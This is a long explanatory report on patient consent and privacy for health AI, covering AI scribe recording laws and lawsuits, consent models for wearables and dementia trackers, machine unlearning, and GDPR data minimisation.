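Few states have laws written for AI scribes, so older laws on recording conversations usually decide whether a clinic must ask. Federal law requires one-party consent, which means a doctor may record a consultation she takes part in without telling the others. Some states require all-party consent, so the doctor, the patient and anyone else taking part, such as the patient's husband, must agree.

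Published counts of the states that require one-party or all-party consent to recording differ. *Use of Voice Recordings in the Consultation of Patients* counts 35 states and the District of Columbia as one-party and 15 states, including California, as all-party. *HIPAA Versus CIPA (California Invasion of Privacy Act)*, citing a 2017 article, counts 39 one-party and 11 all-party states. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* also gives 11 all-party states as of 2026.

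One reason for the disagreement is that some states have different rules for different kinds of conversation. The 39–11 count places Oregon in the one-party group. Oregon lets one party to a phone call record it, but anyone who records an in-person conversation must generally inform everyone taking part. A clinic there that only checked a list of states could follow the wrong rule.

A hospital can comply with HIPAA and still break a state recording law. HIPAA lets hospitals use patient information for treatment, payment and their own operations, and share it with contractors who give written assurances. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* therefore warns against treating HIPAA as a consent rule for every AI scribe.

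According to Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*, the Canadian provinces of Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta all require consent. Alberta also requires that recording a full consultation be essential for care or another permitted purpose, and saving time does not qualify. This requirement applies data minimisation to the recording itself, a protection that American patients lack under a rule based only on who consented.

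### Lawsuits against healthcare providers

Patients have sued several American healthcare providers over recordings made with software from Abridge, a company in Pittsburgh. The accounts below are allegations.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo says he learned only from reading his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July appointment. He alleges that nobody had asked his permission, and that Abridge's software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". He says the clinic apologised when he contacted it and told him the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

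Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and a court order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. His complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a claim covering 100,000 patients could in theory reach $500 million. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

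If software adds the same sentence to every note, as alleged in this case, the sentence shows only that the software ran. No hospital could use it to prove that anyone asked the patient for consent. For the entry to count as evidence, a clinician would have to enter the patient's answer herself.

In early April 2026, three patients brought a proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California. They say they received no clear notice that an AI platform would record their conversations and transmit them outside the clinic. Hughes's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* lists claims under California's recording law, the state's medical confidentiality act and the Federal Wiretap Act. HIPAA Journal notes that the patients do not allege a HIPAA violation, and HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue.

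The law firm Alston & Bird highlights the patients' argument that the violation happens at the moment of recording. If a court accepts this, encrypting the audio or deleting it promptly would not make up for the lack of consent. The patients also argue that a general privacy notice or a passing remark from a clinician may not count as consent.

Their claims under the federal Wiretap Act and California's confidentiality act face particular difficulties. The Wiretap Act normally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, and the doctors took part in the conversations and chose to record them. There is an exception for recordings made in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, which patients have relied on in suits over tracking code on hospital websites. California's act lets providers share information with companies that process medical data for them, so the hospitals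 may argue that they needed no separate authorisation to use Abridge.

Sutter said it takes patient privacy seriously and evaluates and uses technology in line with the law. MemorialCare declined to comment, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*. Abridge is not a defendant. It publishes a script clinicians can use to ask for permission, as EMARKETER points out, so a court may have to examine what staff actually said.

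O'Brien (2026) reported in November, in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, that Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania faces a similar class action. The plaintiffs claim that using AI in this way violates the state's wiretapping law, which generally requires all-party consent. Allegheny's parent company, Highmark Health, also owns an insurer. Abridge (2025) announced a partnership with Highmark that included plans to use the software for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment, during the conversation itself, as well as for notes. A patient who agreed to let software write up her visit would not expect it to help decide whether her insurer pays.

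*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 29 November 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which families accuse Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio of letting Abridge train models on recorded conversations to improve its products. The families say the hospital did not get proper consent from parents and sometimes did not mention the training. The lead plaintiff, whose two children received care there, including mental health services, says nobody disclosed the recording. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

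Ohio generally requires only one party's consent to a recording, so a clinician's agreement could make the recording lawful even if the parents didn't know about it. What happened to the audio afterwards may therefore matter more in Dayton than in the Californian cases. A short request for permission is also more likely to omit this than anything else.

### Whether patients can obtain the audio

In March 2026, an AI scribe recorded a telehealth visit between Gail Renee Raphael and her primary care doctor in Washington state. Her attempt to get the recording started an unusual legal fight, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* In August, a trial judge in Clark County ruled against her in *Raphael v. Mantei*.

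Washington's health records law gives patients access to their records but lets providers withhold information that they compile and use solely for administrative purposes. According to the American Medical Association, which filed a brief supporting the clinic, the judge put the audio in that category and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes. By this reasoning, patients have a right to see the finished note but not the recording used to write it.

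The comparison to handwritten notes is persuasive if the doctor uses the audio only to produce a note and then discards it. But the audio also contains things the patient said that the doctor would not have written down. If the note is wrong, the recording may be the best evidence of the error. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges, even in Washington.

The federal law HIPAA gives patients access to their "designated record set", which includes records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare*, tells clinics to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to this set. But McDermott's *All about AI scribes* warns that busy clinicians may put off finishing a note because they have the recording, which may then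 become part of the record by default.

Some clinics voluntarily give patients the audio. The Californian surgical team in *Use of Voice Recordings in the Consultation of Patients* offers patients a recording of their consultation and keeps a copy in their medical record. Just after the recording starts, the team states the patient's name and that the patient agrees to be recorded. An AI scribe could record consent in the same way, but the evidence would be lost when the audio was deleted. If a vendor deletes files after a month, a patient who wants to use the audio to dispute a note has to get it within that month.

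### What patients gain and what they may hold back

The clearest benefit of AI scribes is to clinicians. One study quoted by Alston & Bird found that they cut documentation time by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment, or roughly 50 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 appointments. After-hours work on records fell by 29.3%. Becker's Hospital Review, on a vendor-sponsored page, describes a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems. Burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though a drop over one month could partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

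AI note-taking software may let doctors look at their patients instead of a screen. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, by Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,893 primary care patients at UC Davis Health in California, carried out in early 2024 before the software was introduced there. 48% expected the software to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Better human contact was the most common benefit in their written comments. The most common worry was inaccurate notes, at 39% of the comments about concerns, compared with 15% for privacy and security and 13% for dislike of being recorded.

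Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, and they were not representative of the clinics' patients. But 87% were over 50, so the survey is more informative about older patients than the one in New York. Only 18% of this older group expected a negative effect. They had not used the tool, and the invitation had told them that doctors would check the notes and patients would be informed.

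However, many of the patients surveyed by Lawrence and colleagues expected to hold back on sensitive subjects. People do not always do what they predict in a survey, but even a few omissions could be serious. Depression is common after a stroke, and heavy drinking can make blood-thinning drugs more dangerous. Saving a few minutes of typing does not justify recording the stroke patient if it leads her to hide either problem from her doctor.

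AI scribes help in nearly every appointment, but the risk is concentrated in those that touch on sensitive subjects. This is a reason to turn the scribe off for some conversations rather than abandon it. According to *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, staff at one Californian institution must not use the scribe with patients seen for abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care, and must stop recording if any of these subjects comes up. By then the recording already includes some of what the patient said, so the clinic also needs a way to delete that part.

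Almost anything said in psychotherapy may be sensitive, so a list of subjects that must not be recorded will not help much. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly record sessions with AI. Since November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors and therapists under its licensing board to address informed consent and the client's right to opt out.

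### Verbal, written, annual and per-visit consent

Clinics that decide to ask can do so in several ways, and each works better for some purposes than for others.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, at each visit | She can decide in light of what she wants to discuss that day | Leaves little proof, and she may not want to refuse her doctor to her face |
| Written, at each visit | Gives better proof and room for detail | Takes time, and people sign without reading |
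| Written, once a year | She can read it at home | She may forget it, and it does not cover whoever comes with her |
| Written once a year, plus verbal at each visit | Combines detail with a current choice | Costs the clinic the most effort |

Some patients can't easily sign a form. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes home visits in which a palliative care team chose verbal consent because many of its patients had limited physical function. A stroke that weakens the writing hand also makes signing difficult.

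Written consent can also be too broad. The University of Kansas Medical Center obtains it, although most of its patients receive care in Kansas or Missouri and neither state requires a patient's consent to audio recording. According to *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence*, the consent form covers all technology used in consultations. A patient who objects only to the scribe needs a way to say so.

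Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants healthcare providers to ask for consent repeatedly and separately from other paperwork, and to let patients withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026). UC San Diego Health largely meets these demands. It asks for written consent every year and verbal consent at every visit, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune report carried by ArcaMax.

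This combination also fits what patients at UC Davis wanted. Leiserowitz and colleagues asked them when they would like to hear about the scribe, and no option drew a majority: 43% chose the time of booking, 32% arrival in the examination room and 15% arrival at the clinic.

The annual form should give the vendor's name and the retention period, and offer a separate choice about product improvement. The doctor's request at the visit can then be short. She might say that she would like to record the visit so that software can draft her notes, that an outside company will receive the audio and delete it after 30 days, and that she can stop the recording at any time. She should then ask the patient and her husband separately whether they agree, and type the notes herself if either says no.

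## Consent to continuous monitoring, including by people who cannot fully consent

A wrist sensor or a connected wheelchair records continuously, so there is no natural point at which to ask for consent again. An AI scribe stops recording when the appointment ends, and the clinic can ask again at the next one. A stroke patient may sign one form when her therapist hands over the device, which may then collect data every day for five years.

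### Why one signature does not last

People stop noticing a device they wear all the time. In *Healthcare Professionals' Views on the Use of Passive Sensing and Machine Learning*, mental health clinicians warned that patients might forget a sensor was recording, or agree to monitoring and later become too ill to consent. They thought consent had to be ongoing.

The device can also change after the patient signs. After a software update, a wheelchair that used to detect only obstacles might also recognise people, or a step counter might estimate the risk of a fall.

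*From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* warns that software may reinterpret data already collected on ordinary movement, sleep or typing as signs of cognitive decline. A woman who let her therapist count her steps has not agreed to a dementia assessment, and she may not want one. The article recommends telling people whether a company stores raw GPS routes or only figures calculated from them, and what happens if the software detects a raised risk.

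Few people can picture such inferences from a consent form. Breslin, Shareck and Fuller (2019), in *Research ethics for mobile sensing device use by vulnerable populations*, recommend showing participants maps of their own movements and explaining what others could deduce from them, including where they live and work. Gaps in the data can also be revealing. If someone switches off a tracker every Thursday evening, an observer learns that they keep that time private. The recommendation is based on earlier literature and one author's week of wearing three devices, so it is not a tested method. It would still give patients something concrete to reconsider when they are asked to renew their consent.

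Asking for consent before every reading would be impossible. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* suggests letting users pause recording or delete data. Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, add the option of an expiry date for the data.

### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

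Much of the debate about consent over time comes from biobanks, which store samples and health data for studies that nobody has planned yet. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* defines specific consent as agreement to a single study after receiving detailed information about it. Broad consent covers many future studies that the participant knows only in outline. Tiered consent lets participants choose among options, which, according to *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Related to the Inclusion of Individuals*, might be the current study only, future studies of one condition, or unlimited use. Dynamic consent adds a way for people to receive news and change their choices, usually through an online account.

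| Model | What the wheelchair user sees | What she can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | A request about one use, such as testing new braking software | She decides afresh for each use | Frequent requests, which delay research |
| Broad | One agreement to future research under stated rules | Usually she can only withdraw | She doesn't know what the studies will be |
| Tiered | A menu, such as yes to stroke research and no to companies | Her options at the start, and later ones if the system allows it | Somebody has to track and obey each person's choices |
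| Dynamic | An account showing current uses and her choices | Any optional choice, at any time | A platform to maintain, tiring requests and trouble for people who rarely go online |

The longest trial of dynamic consent in practice suggests that people seldom change their choices when they can. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a health study that recruited 13,393 adults in a valley in northern Italy between 2011 and 2018. Participants could revise several choices online or by telephone, but only 22 did so over those years. Nearly all participants (99.7%) had agreed to let the study share coded data with research partners.

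*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports on an Australian pilot that offered an online consent tool to people in a study of inherited heart disease. Only 15.5% of those offered it at recruitment registered, and 11.8% of those offered it later by email. None of the 91 users came back to change a choice. The researchers emailed 50 users to say that they had shared their data, as these users had requested, and none logged in again. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in knowledge, trust or regret, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

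Whether patients make detailed consent choices seems to depend at least as much on the design of the tool as on how much they care. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,212 people who had genetic screening before or early in pregnancy. They could answer ten detailed questions about future research; 23.5% did, and the rest gave broad consent. Most people enrolled through a website where the questions were on an optional page, and 91% of the website users who made no choices had never opened it. When the page was part of the enrolment sequence, 75 of 86 people answered, and when staff sat with participants, all 132 did. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, but the differences are very large.

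Some 78% of those who answered allowed universities to use their samples and data, but only 34% allowed companies to, a difference that broad consent would have hidden. Changes to answers clustered around events. Of the 282 people who changed theirs, 42 did so within a week of receiving their test results and 43 after an email saying that the website would soon close. A wheelchair clinic could therefore ask patients again when circumstances change, such as with a major update, a new diagnosis or a new company receiving the data.

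People who never change their consent settings may still have changed their minds. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research in which biobank participants' initial preferences did not reliably predict their later views. More information can also change people's choices. In a randomised trial, *To share or not to share* (2011), researchers gave 323 participants in genome studies one of three types of consent form. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that 84% agreed to the public release of their data, but only 53% still chose it after the researchers had explained all the options, including restricted databases.

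Surveys disagree about which kind of consent people prefer. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39% of 5,086 respondents wanted researchers to ask them about every project and 18% wanted to decide only once. In *Patients’ Willingness to Provide Their Clinical Data for Research Purposes*, 59% of 838 cancer patients accepted broad consent and 39% accepted specific consent. The cancer patients were told that more control could make research harder, which may account for part of the difference. There is even less evidence on how well people understand consent. Only seven of the 75 studies reviewed in *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* compared consent models.

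For sensor data, *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* proposes combining parts of dynamic consent with broad consent that people understand in more depth. This seems sensible for the wheelchair user. She could agree broadly to university research on stroke, decide separately about company use and location data, and hear from the clinic when a use falls outside what she accepted.

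### Location tracking and dementia

Participants in the Italian study also said what should happen to their data if they died or lost capacity. Most (86%) allowed further research, 9% wanted the data anonymised and 5% wanted everything destroyed. Such wishes are fairly easy to follow for frozen samples but harder for a GPS tracker, because the wearer may object to it now, whatever they said years earlier.

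Estimates of how many people with dementia wander range from 15% to 60%, and some who wander come to serious harm. Families often turn to GPS tracking only after a relative has gone missing for a long time, according to *Experiences of family caregivers taking care getting lost of persons with dementia*. By then, the person with dementia may find the decision about tracking much harder to understand.

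A person diagnosed with dementia may still be able to consent to monitoring. In Nunnelley and colleagues' report on the Sherbrooke wheelchair, Tess Sheldon explains that Ontario law presumes capacity and recognises that it can change with time and context. A person can have capacity and still reject medical advice. A man might understand that a bracelet shows his daughter where he is, but be unable to weigh the manufacturer's terms on selling data.

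Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In supported decision-making, the person still decides, with help. If a man is asked to wear a monitoring bracelet, for example, his daughter might explain it when he is most alert, use a map of his usual walk and let him try it for a week. The UN committee that monitors the treaty wants such support to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, entirely. When Canada ratified the treaty, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making, and Ontario still uses it.

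A substitute decision-maker in Ontario must follow the person's earlier wishes, values and beliefs. Sheldon notes that relatives may not know what the person would have thought about a new technology, and that nobody can write instructions about a device that does not exist yet. Advance wishes will therefore stay useful longer if they describe purposes and limits. "My daughter may look up where I am if I am two hours late, but nobody may follow my daily walks" would still make sense after the family replaced a tracking bracelet with another device.

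A person who can no longer give legal consent can still cooperate with monitoring or object to it, so carers should keep checking that the person assents. If a patient pulls off a monitoring bracelet every morning, the strap may itch or the patient may hate being followed, and carers need to find out which.

People with dementia and their carers sometimes disagree about how to balance privacy and safety. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia, ten of them at an early stage, and 15 family carers in Germany. The researchers described one bracelet that constantly sent the wearer's location and another that sent an alert only when the wearer left an agreed area. Most interviewees had never used the device they were judging. Both groups saw benefits for independence, but many interviewees strongly rejected constant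 tracking. Some carers would restrict privacy for safety, while some people with dementia would accept more danger to keep their privacy. One man with dementia predicted that a wearer who kept going to a forbidden lake would be reproached afterwards.

Strobl, Sakowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*, gave 17 members of the German public 16 hours to hear from experts and write recommendations. The group supported tracking if it was completely voluntary, and warned that a care home might make it a condition of admission. If a person could no longer consent and was a danger to themselves or others, the group wanted a court to authorise tracking. They agreed that trackers should collect only what carers need to find someone who is lost, ideally without storing routes. They disagreed about how precise the location should be. Some wanted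 it to within 100 metres, some to within 10 metres and others as exactly as possible.

Their deepest disagreement was about freedom. Most thought a tracker made a person freer because he could go out alone more safely. A minority thought freedom meant acting without outside control, including taking some risks. The majority's argument is strong when the realistic alternative is locking the person in, but much weaker if he would have gone out anyway and the tracker merely lets his family call him back from places they dislike.

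The group also left open what to do when an advance directive conflicts with what the person wants now. The earlier decision deserves weight because the person understood the consequences better when making it. But the person now has to wear the bracelet, and could not have known how it would feel. Since a family can remove a tracker and try something else, they should normally pause its use if the person is persistently distressed, even if the person once agreed to it. The exception is when the person faces a serious danger that nothing less intrusive would prevent.

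Better design would avoid some of these conflicts. Neal, Craven and colleagues (2025), in *Digital assistive technologies for community-dwelling people with dementia*, examined 112 reviews and found that many developers consulted people with dementia as informants but did not involve them as co-designers. This was a particular problem for GPS trackers and led to designs that did not suit their users and neglected security.

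### When the device will not work without the data

Someone with full capacity may still have no real choice. Levien and Pannek (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in neurogenic lower urinary tract dysfunction*, count dependence on assistive technology among the vulnerabilities of people with spinal cord injury. Sheldon argues that, for disabled people generally, an imbalance of power can undermine consent even to tools that providers call optional.

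Whether a wheelchair needs to share data depends partly on how it is engineered. The Sherbrooke chair can drive without sending data out. Its developers have sometimes updated its software remotely, but Ferland said they could do this by cable. He also thought users might be able to switch off mapping and let the chair avoid obstacles from live readings alone. A manufacturer that says its chair cannot work without uploading maps should therefore explain why. A user should be able to refuse the upload, although she cannot sensibly refuse a reading the chair needs to brake and still keep automatic braking.

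Participants in the Sherbrooke workshop doubted that users and clinicians could protect privacy by themselves. Patients may assume that a device is safe for their privacy because a health professional recommended it. A university team may protect data carefully during research, but a company may later build a business on selling the data. The privacy group therefore suggested that regulation might have to set clear duties, especially for developers. For example, regulation could require basic functions, such as driving and braking, to keep working when a user refuses to share data that these functions do not need.

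### People who never agreed

The user's consent does not cover her husband, her care worker or a stranger in a lift. The Sherbrooke team is exploring navigation that would recognise people and steer around those who are talking to each other, which requires cameras that can detect identity, position and orientation. The developers plan to label people anonymously, for example as "person A". This would keep names out of the software, but her husband would still be easy to recognise as the other person in the flat.

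Löbe and Petersen asked interviewees about a camera that detects negative emotions in a person with dementia. One relative said he himself would probably object to the filming, and another carer thought that constant monitoring would change how carers work. Some interviewees argued that a nursing home has too many people for everyone to consent.

The GDPR's exception for household activities does not cover every private camera. The directive that the GDPR replaced had a similar exception, and the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Ryneš* (2014) that this exception did not apply to a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. A company that receives recordings for its own purposes cannot rely on the GDPR's exception either.

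A wheelchair user can ask her husband and regular care workers for consent, and can switch off optional recording when a visitor objects, but she cannot ask everyone in a shopping centre. The workshop's consent group suggested asking what a device should not record, and why. For passers-by, a reasonable answer is that the chair should not record anything it does not need in order to avoid them, so it could measure the distance to a person and discard the image at once. Another participant warned that a bank might still turn a user away because its staff did not believe that the mapping was off.

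### Withdrawing consent, step by step

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, and it does not directly affect data that a hospital holds on another legal basis. For the stroke patient, leaving involves several separate actions.

The first is to stop collection. Breslin and colleagues ask whether a GPS device keeps recording after the wearer takes it off, and whether it has a power button she can control. Deleting an app may not stop collection if the wheelchair has its own mobile connection. The company should confirm the date the last reading arrived.

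She may also want her stored data deleted. It may be on the device, on her phone, in the manufacturer's cloud, in the clinic's files and with research partners. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure in many cases, with exceptions that include some health care, legal duties and research that deletion would seriously impair. If a company has truly anonymised her records, it can no longer tell which ones are hers to delete. Partial deletion can help someone who does not want to withdraw altogether. Breslin and colleagues describe an app for people with tinnitus that let them delete data from a chosen period.

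If a model has already learned from a patient's data, deleting the training file leaves the model unchanged, because training has adjusted its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Whether European law treats such a model as personal data depends on the case, particularly on whether anyone could extract information about individuals from it.

### Removing a patient from a trained model

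The surest way to remove the influence of a patient's data from a model is to delete the data and retrain the model from the beginning. This can be expensive, and a developer who receives a request every week would be retraining constantly. Machine unlearning refers to methods meant to achieve the same result with less work.

One of these, SISA, prepares for deletion before training starts. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) summarises its parts as sharding, slicing and aggregation. With gait data from 10,000 patients, it could work like this:

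1. The developer divides the patients into 20 groups of 500 and trains a separate model on each group.
2. Within each group, the developer adds the data in portions and saves a copy of the model before each new portion.
3. The system combines the 20 models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. When a patient withdraws, the developer deletes her data, goes back to the copy saved before her portion and retrains that one model from there.

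The other 19 models never used her data, so they need no change. This is exact unlearning, since nothing she contributed remains. But each model learns from only 500 people, which may make it worse at recognising unusual ways of walking. And if one person from each of the 20 groups withdrew, every model would need retraining. *GRIN+* (2026), a paper on medical data, adds that SISA disrupts normal training and needs a lot of storage and computation.

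Most recent work therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to resemble one that was never trained on the patient's data. Some methods estimate how much the patient's record influenced each parameter and reverse the effect. Others retrain only part of the model. According to *GRIN+*, developers often have to choose between leaving traces of the deleted data and making the model less accurate for everyone else.

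Certified removal puts a mathematical limit on what may remain. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. For any set of possible models *S*, the method must guarantee that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(model after removal is in *S*) / P(model retrained without her is in *S*) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, the two procedures are indistinguishable. If ε is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one than under the other. These guarantees are much easier to prove for simple models than for the large neural networks that analyse video or speech.

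Without a guarantee that the data was removed, someone has to test whether the removal worked. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) explains that the usual standard for comparison is a model retrained without the deleted data. But a developer who has to build that model could use it instead of the one being tested. Another common test is membership inference, which uses a model's responses to infer whether a particular record was in its training data.

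Such tests may fail to detect deletions. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) examines how the number of things a tester can measure limits the share of deletions that the test can reliably detect. A patient whose app shows her only a single fall-risk score would have very little to measure. Deletion is also harder to detect when the model has learned from similar patients. Even after a perfect deletion of her data, a gait model may still interpret her walk correctly because it learned from hundreds of other people with a weak left leg.

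Medical researchers have only recently begun to build standard tests of methods for deleting patient data. *AMNESIA* (2026) contains 70,560 questions and answers drawn from 8,820 patient notes, and lists withdrawn consent among the reasons hospitals will keep receiving deletion requests. *REMEDI* (2026) covers requests from individual patients as well as cases where a hospital must remove a group's data because a sharing agreement has expired. Success on clinical text would not show that a method also works on gait recordings or location histories.

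For now, a company should not promise to remove a patient's data from its models unless it is prepared to retrain them without that data or can prove that another method has an equivalent result. Before training begins, it should tell her whether her data can be removed later and give her a deadline for withholding it. It should also record which patients' data it used to train each version. If it retrains a model, it must also replace the old one on every wheelchair that runs it.

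## How to collect and keep less data without making the system fail

A company that never collected a patient's readings does not have to remove them from its models later. Data minimisation also protects patients who never read the consent form. But a fall detector that collects too little data will miss falls, so its developers need a way to decide how much is enough.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

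Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, treat these as three separate requirements. For a stroke patient's wrist sensor, they mean roughly the following:

- Adequate: the data must be enough for the job. A fall detector that takes too few readings to notice a fall breaks the rule by collecting too little.
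- Relevant: each kind of data must have a real connection to the purpose. How much she moves her weak arm is relevant to her rehabilitation, but the contacts on her phone are not.
- Necessary: the company must not take more than it needs, in kinds of data or in amount. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, the test is whether the organisation could reasonably achieve its purpose some other way.

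The data minimisation rule sets no fixed limit on the volume of data, as the legal commentary *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* points out. Recording every movement of a patient's wrist might be lawful in a study of tremor but unlawful in an app that only counts steps. A vague purpose such as "improving our services" would make almost any data look necessary, so the GDPR also requires purposes to be specific. The processing must also be proportionate to those purposes, according to *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR?*, a guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

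*From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) reports at least 166 European fines for breaches of data minimisation. One went to a delivery company that recorded its drivers' positions every 12 seconds, or 2,400 times in an eight-hour shift. A tax agency was fined €2.75 million for using applicants' citizenship to look for fraud in childcare benefits, when their residency status would have worked as well. Norway's tax authority, by contrast, considered 500 variables for a system that detects tax errors and used only 30.

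### Necessity as an optimisation problem

The legal text does not explain how to tell which data a machine learning model needs. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turn this into a mathematical problem: remove as many entries as possible from the training data without increasing the model's loss, a number that grows with its errors, by more than a set tolerance. Staab and colleagues look for a transformation *g* that makes each person's record less detailed, and they test how much an attacker could still learn from the result. Combining the two ideas gives this problem:

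choose *g* to minimise *R*(*g*), subject to *L*(*g*) − *L*(full data) ≤ α

Here *x* is the patient's full record and *g*(*x*) is the version the hospital receives. *L*(*g*) is the loss of the best model that sees only *g*(*x*), *R*(*g*) is how well an attacker could reconstruct the rest of *x*, and α is the tolerance. If *x* contains an age of 67 and a step count of 3,412, *g*(*x*) might contain "65 to 74" and "3,000 to 3,999".

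*R* measures an attacker's success instead of the amount of data removed, and the difference matters. Staab and colleagues give the example of a medical attribute with four possible values, two of which mean that the patient needs medication. A hospital could merge the four values into two pairs, which discards the same amount of information however the values are paired. But if it puts the two medication values together, anyone who sees the pair knows whether the patient needs medication, whereas pairing each of them with one of the other values hides this.

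No formula can set α, the acceptable drop in accuracy. Using a bank's marketing records on 11,162 customers, Ganesh and colleagues could cut the training data to 18.75% of its original size if they accepted a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% if they accepted 5%. Either drop may matter little for a marketing campaign. But suppose a fall detector catches 950 of every 1,000 falls, and a version that uses less detailed data catches 930. The second version gives everyone who wears the device more privacy, but it misses 20 more falls, which could leave people on the floor without help. Engineers can calculate the gain in privacy and the number of missed falls, but the people who may fall should have a say in whether the gain is worth it. Minimisation may also harm small groups most, which an average detection rate can hide.

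Aslam and colleagues describe several ways to make the choice between accuracy and privacy explicit. A developer can give each a numerical weight and pick the version with the best total score, or set a minimum standard for one and do as well as possible on the other. The second approach suits a safety device better, because a hospital can tell patients that it required the fall detector to catch 95% of falls and then chose the least revealing version that did. A weighted score would let a large gain in privacy make up for missed falls.

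Many different subsets of the data may also be enough for the same purpose. Ganesh and colleagues ran the same method five times on the bank data, removing 75% of the entries each time. The remaining sets overlapped by at most 25.51%, so a company can show that its data are sufficient without showing that it needed those particular data. It could look for an equally useful set that reveals less. When the researchers adjusted their method to avoid the most identifying features in a set of handwritten digits, they cut the risk of re-identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

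A model may already be in use when somebody asks whether it needs all its inputs. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) edit such a model to minimise *d* + λ*r*, where *d* measures how far its answers depart from the original's, *r* counts the inputs it still uses, and λ sets how much change is acceptable for each input dropped. The developer can then stop collecting the inputs that the edited model ignores. Choosing λ involves the same value judgement as choosing α.

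### What a hospital can leave out, and when

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review the available techniques with the example of a hospital that wants to predict disease. It collects data from forms, surveys and medical devices, and pays a cloud company to train and run the model. The hospital has three basic options:

- Use fewer records. This protects the patients it leaves out, but does nothing for those who remain. A model trained repeatedly on a small group may even memorise more about each of them.
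- Use less detail about each patient. The hospital can drop an attribute altogether, replace an exact age with an age band, or add random noise to a value.
- Transform the records into something people cannot read, such as a list of numbers that a neural network has calculated from them. This can hide sensitive attributes, but it also makes it harder for doctors to check the model's reasoning.

The hospital must also decide whether to minimise the data before or after they leave the patient. If a paper form asks only for an age band, no one at the hospital can leak the patient's exact age. If the hospital collects her date of birth and converts it to an age band later, she has to trust the hospital with the date. Minimising first is safer, but for sensor data it requires a device that can do the calculation.

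The 2025 review lists six points at which someone might gain access to the data. The table applies them to the wrist sensor and adds a measure that would help at each.

| What an intruder or curious insider could see | In the wrist sensor example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as patients send them | Recordings from volunteers on their way to the hospital | Calculating features on the device |
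| Training data after preparation | The cleaned file that the hospital sends to the cloud company | Dropping columns the model does not need |
| New data as a patient sends them | The stroke patient's daily readings | Running the fall detector on her wrist |
| New data after preparation | Her readings on their way to the cloud model | Running the model at the hospital |
| Stored data | The archive at the clinic or sensor company | Deleting on schedule |
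| The trained model | A copy of the model, or its answers to many queries | Differential privacy during training |

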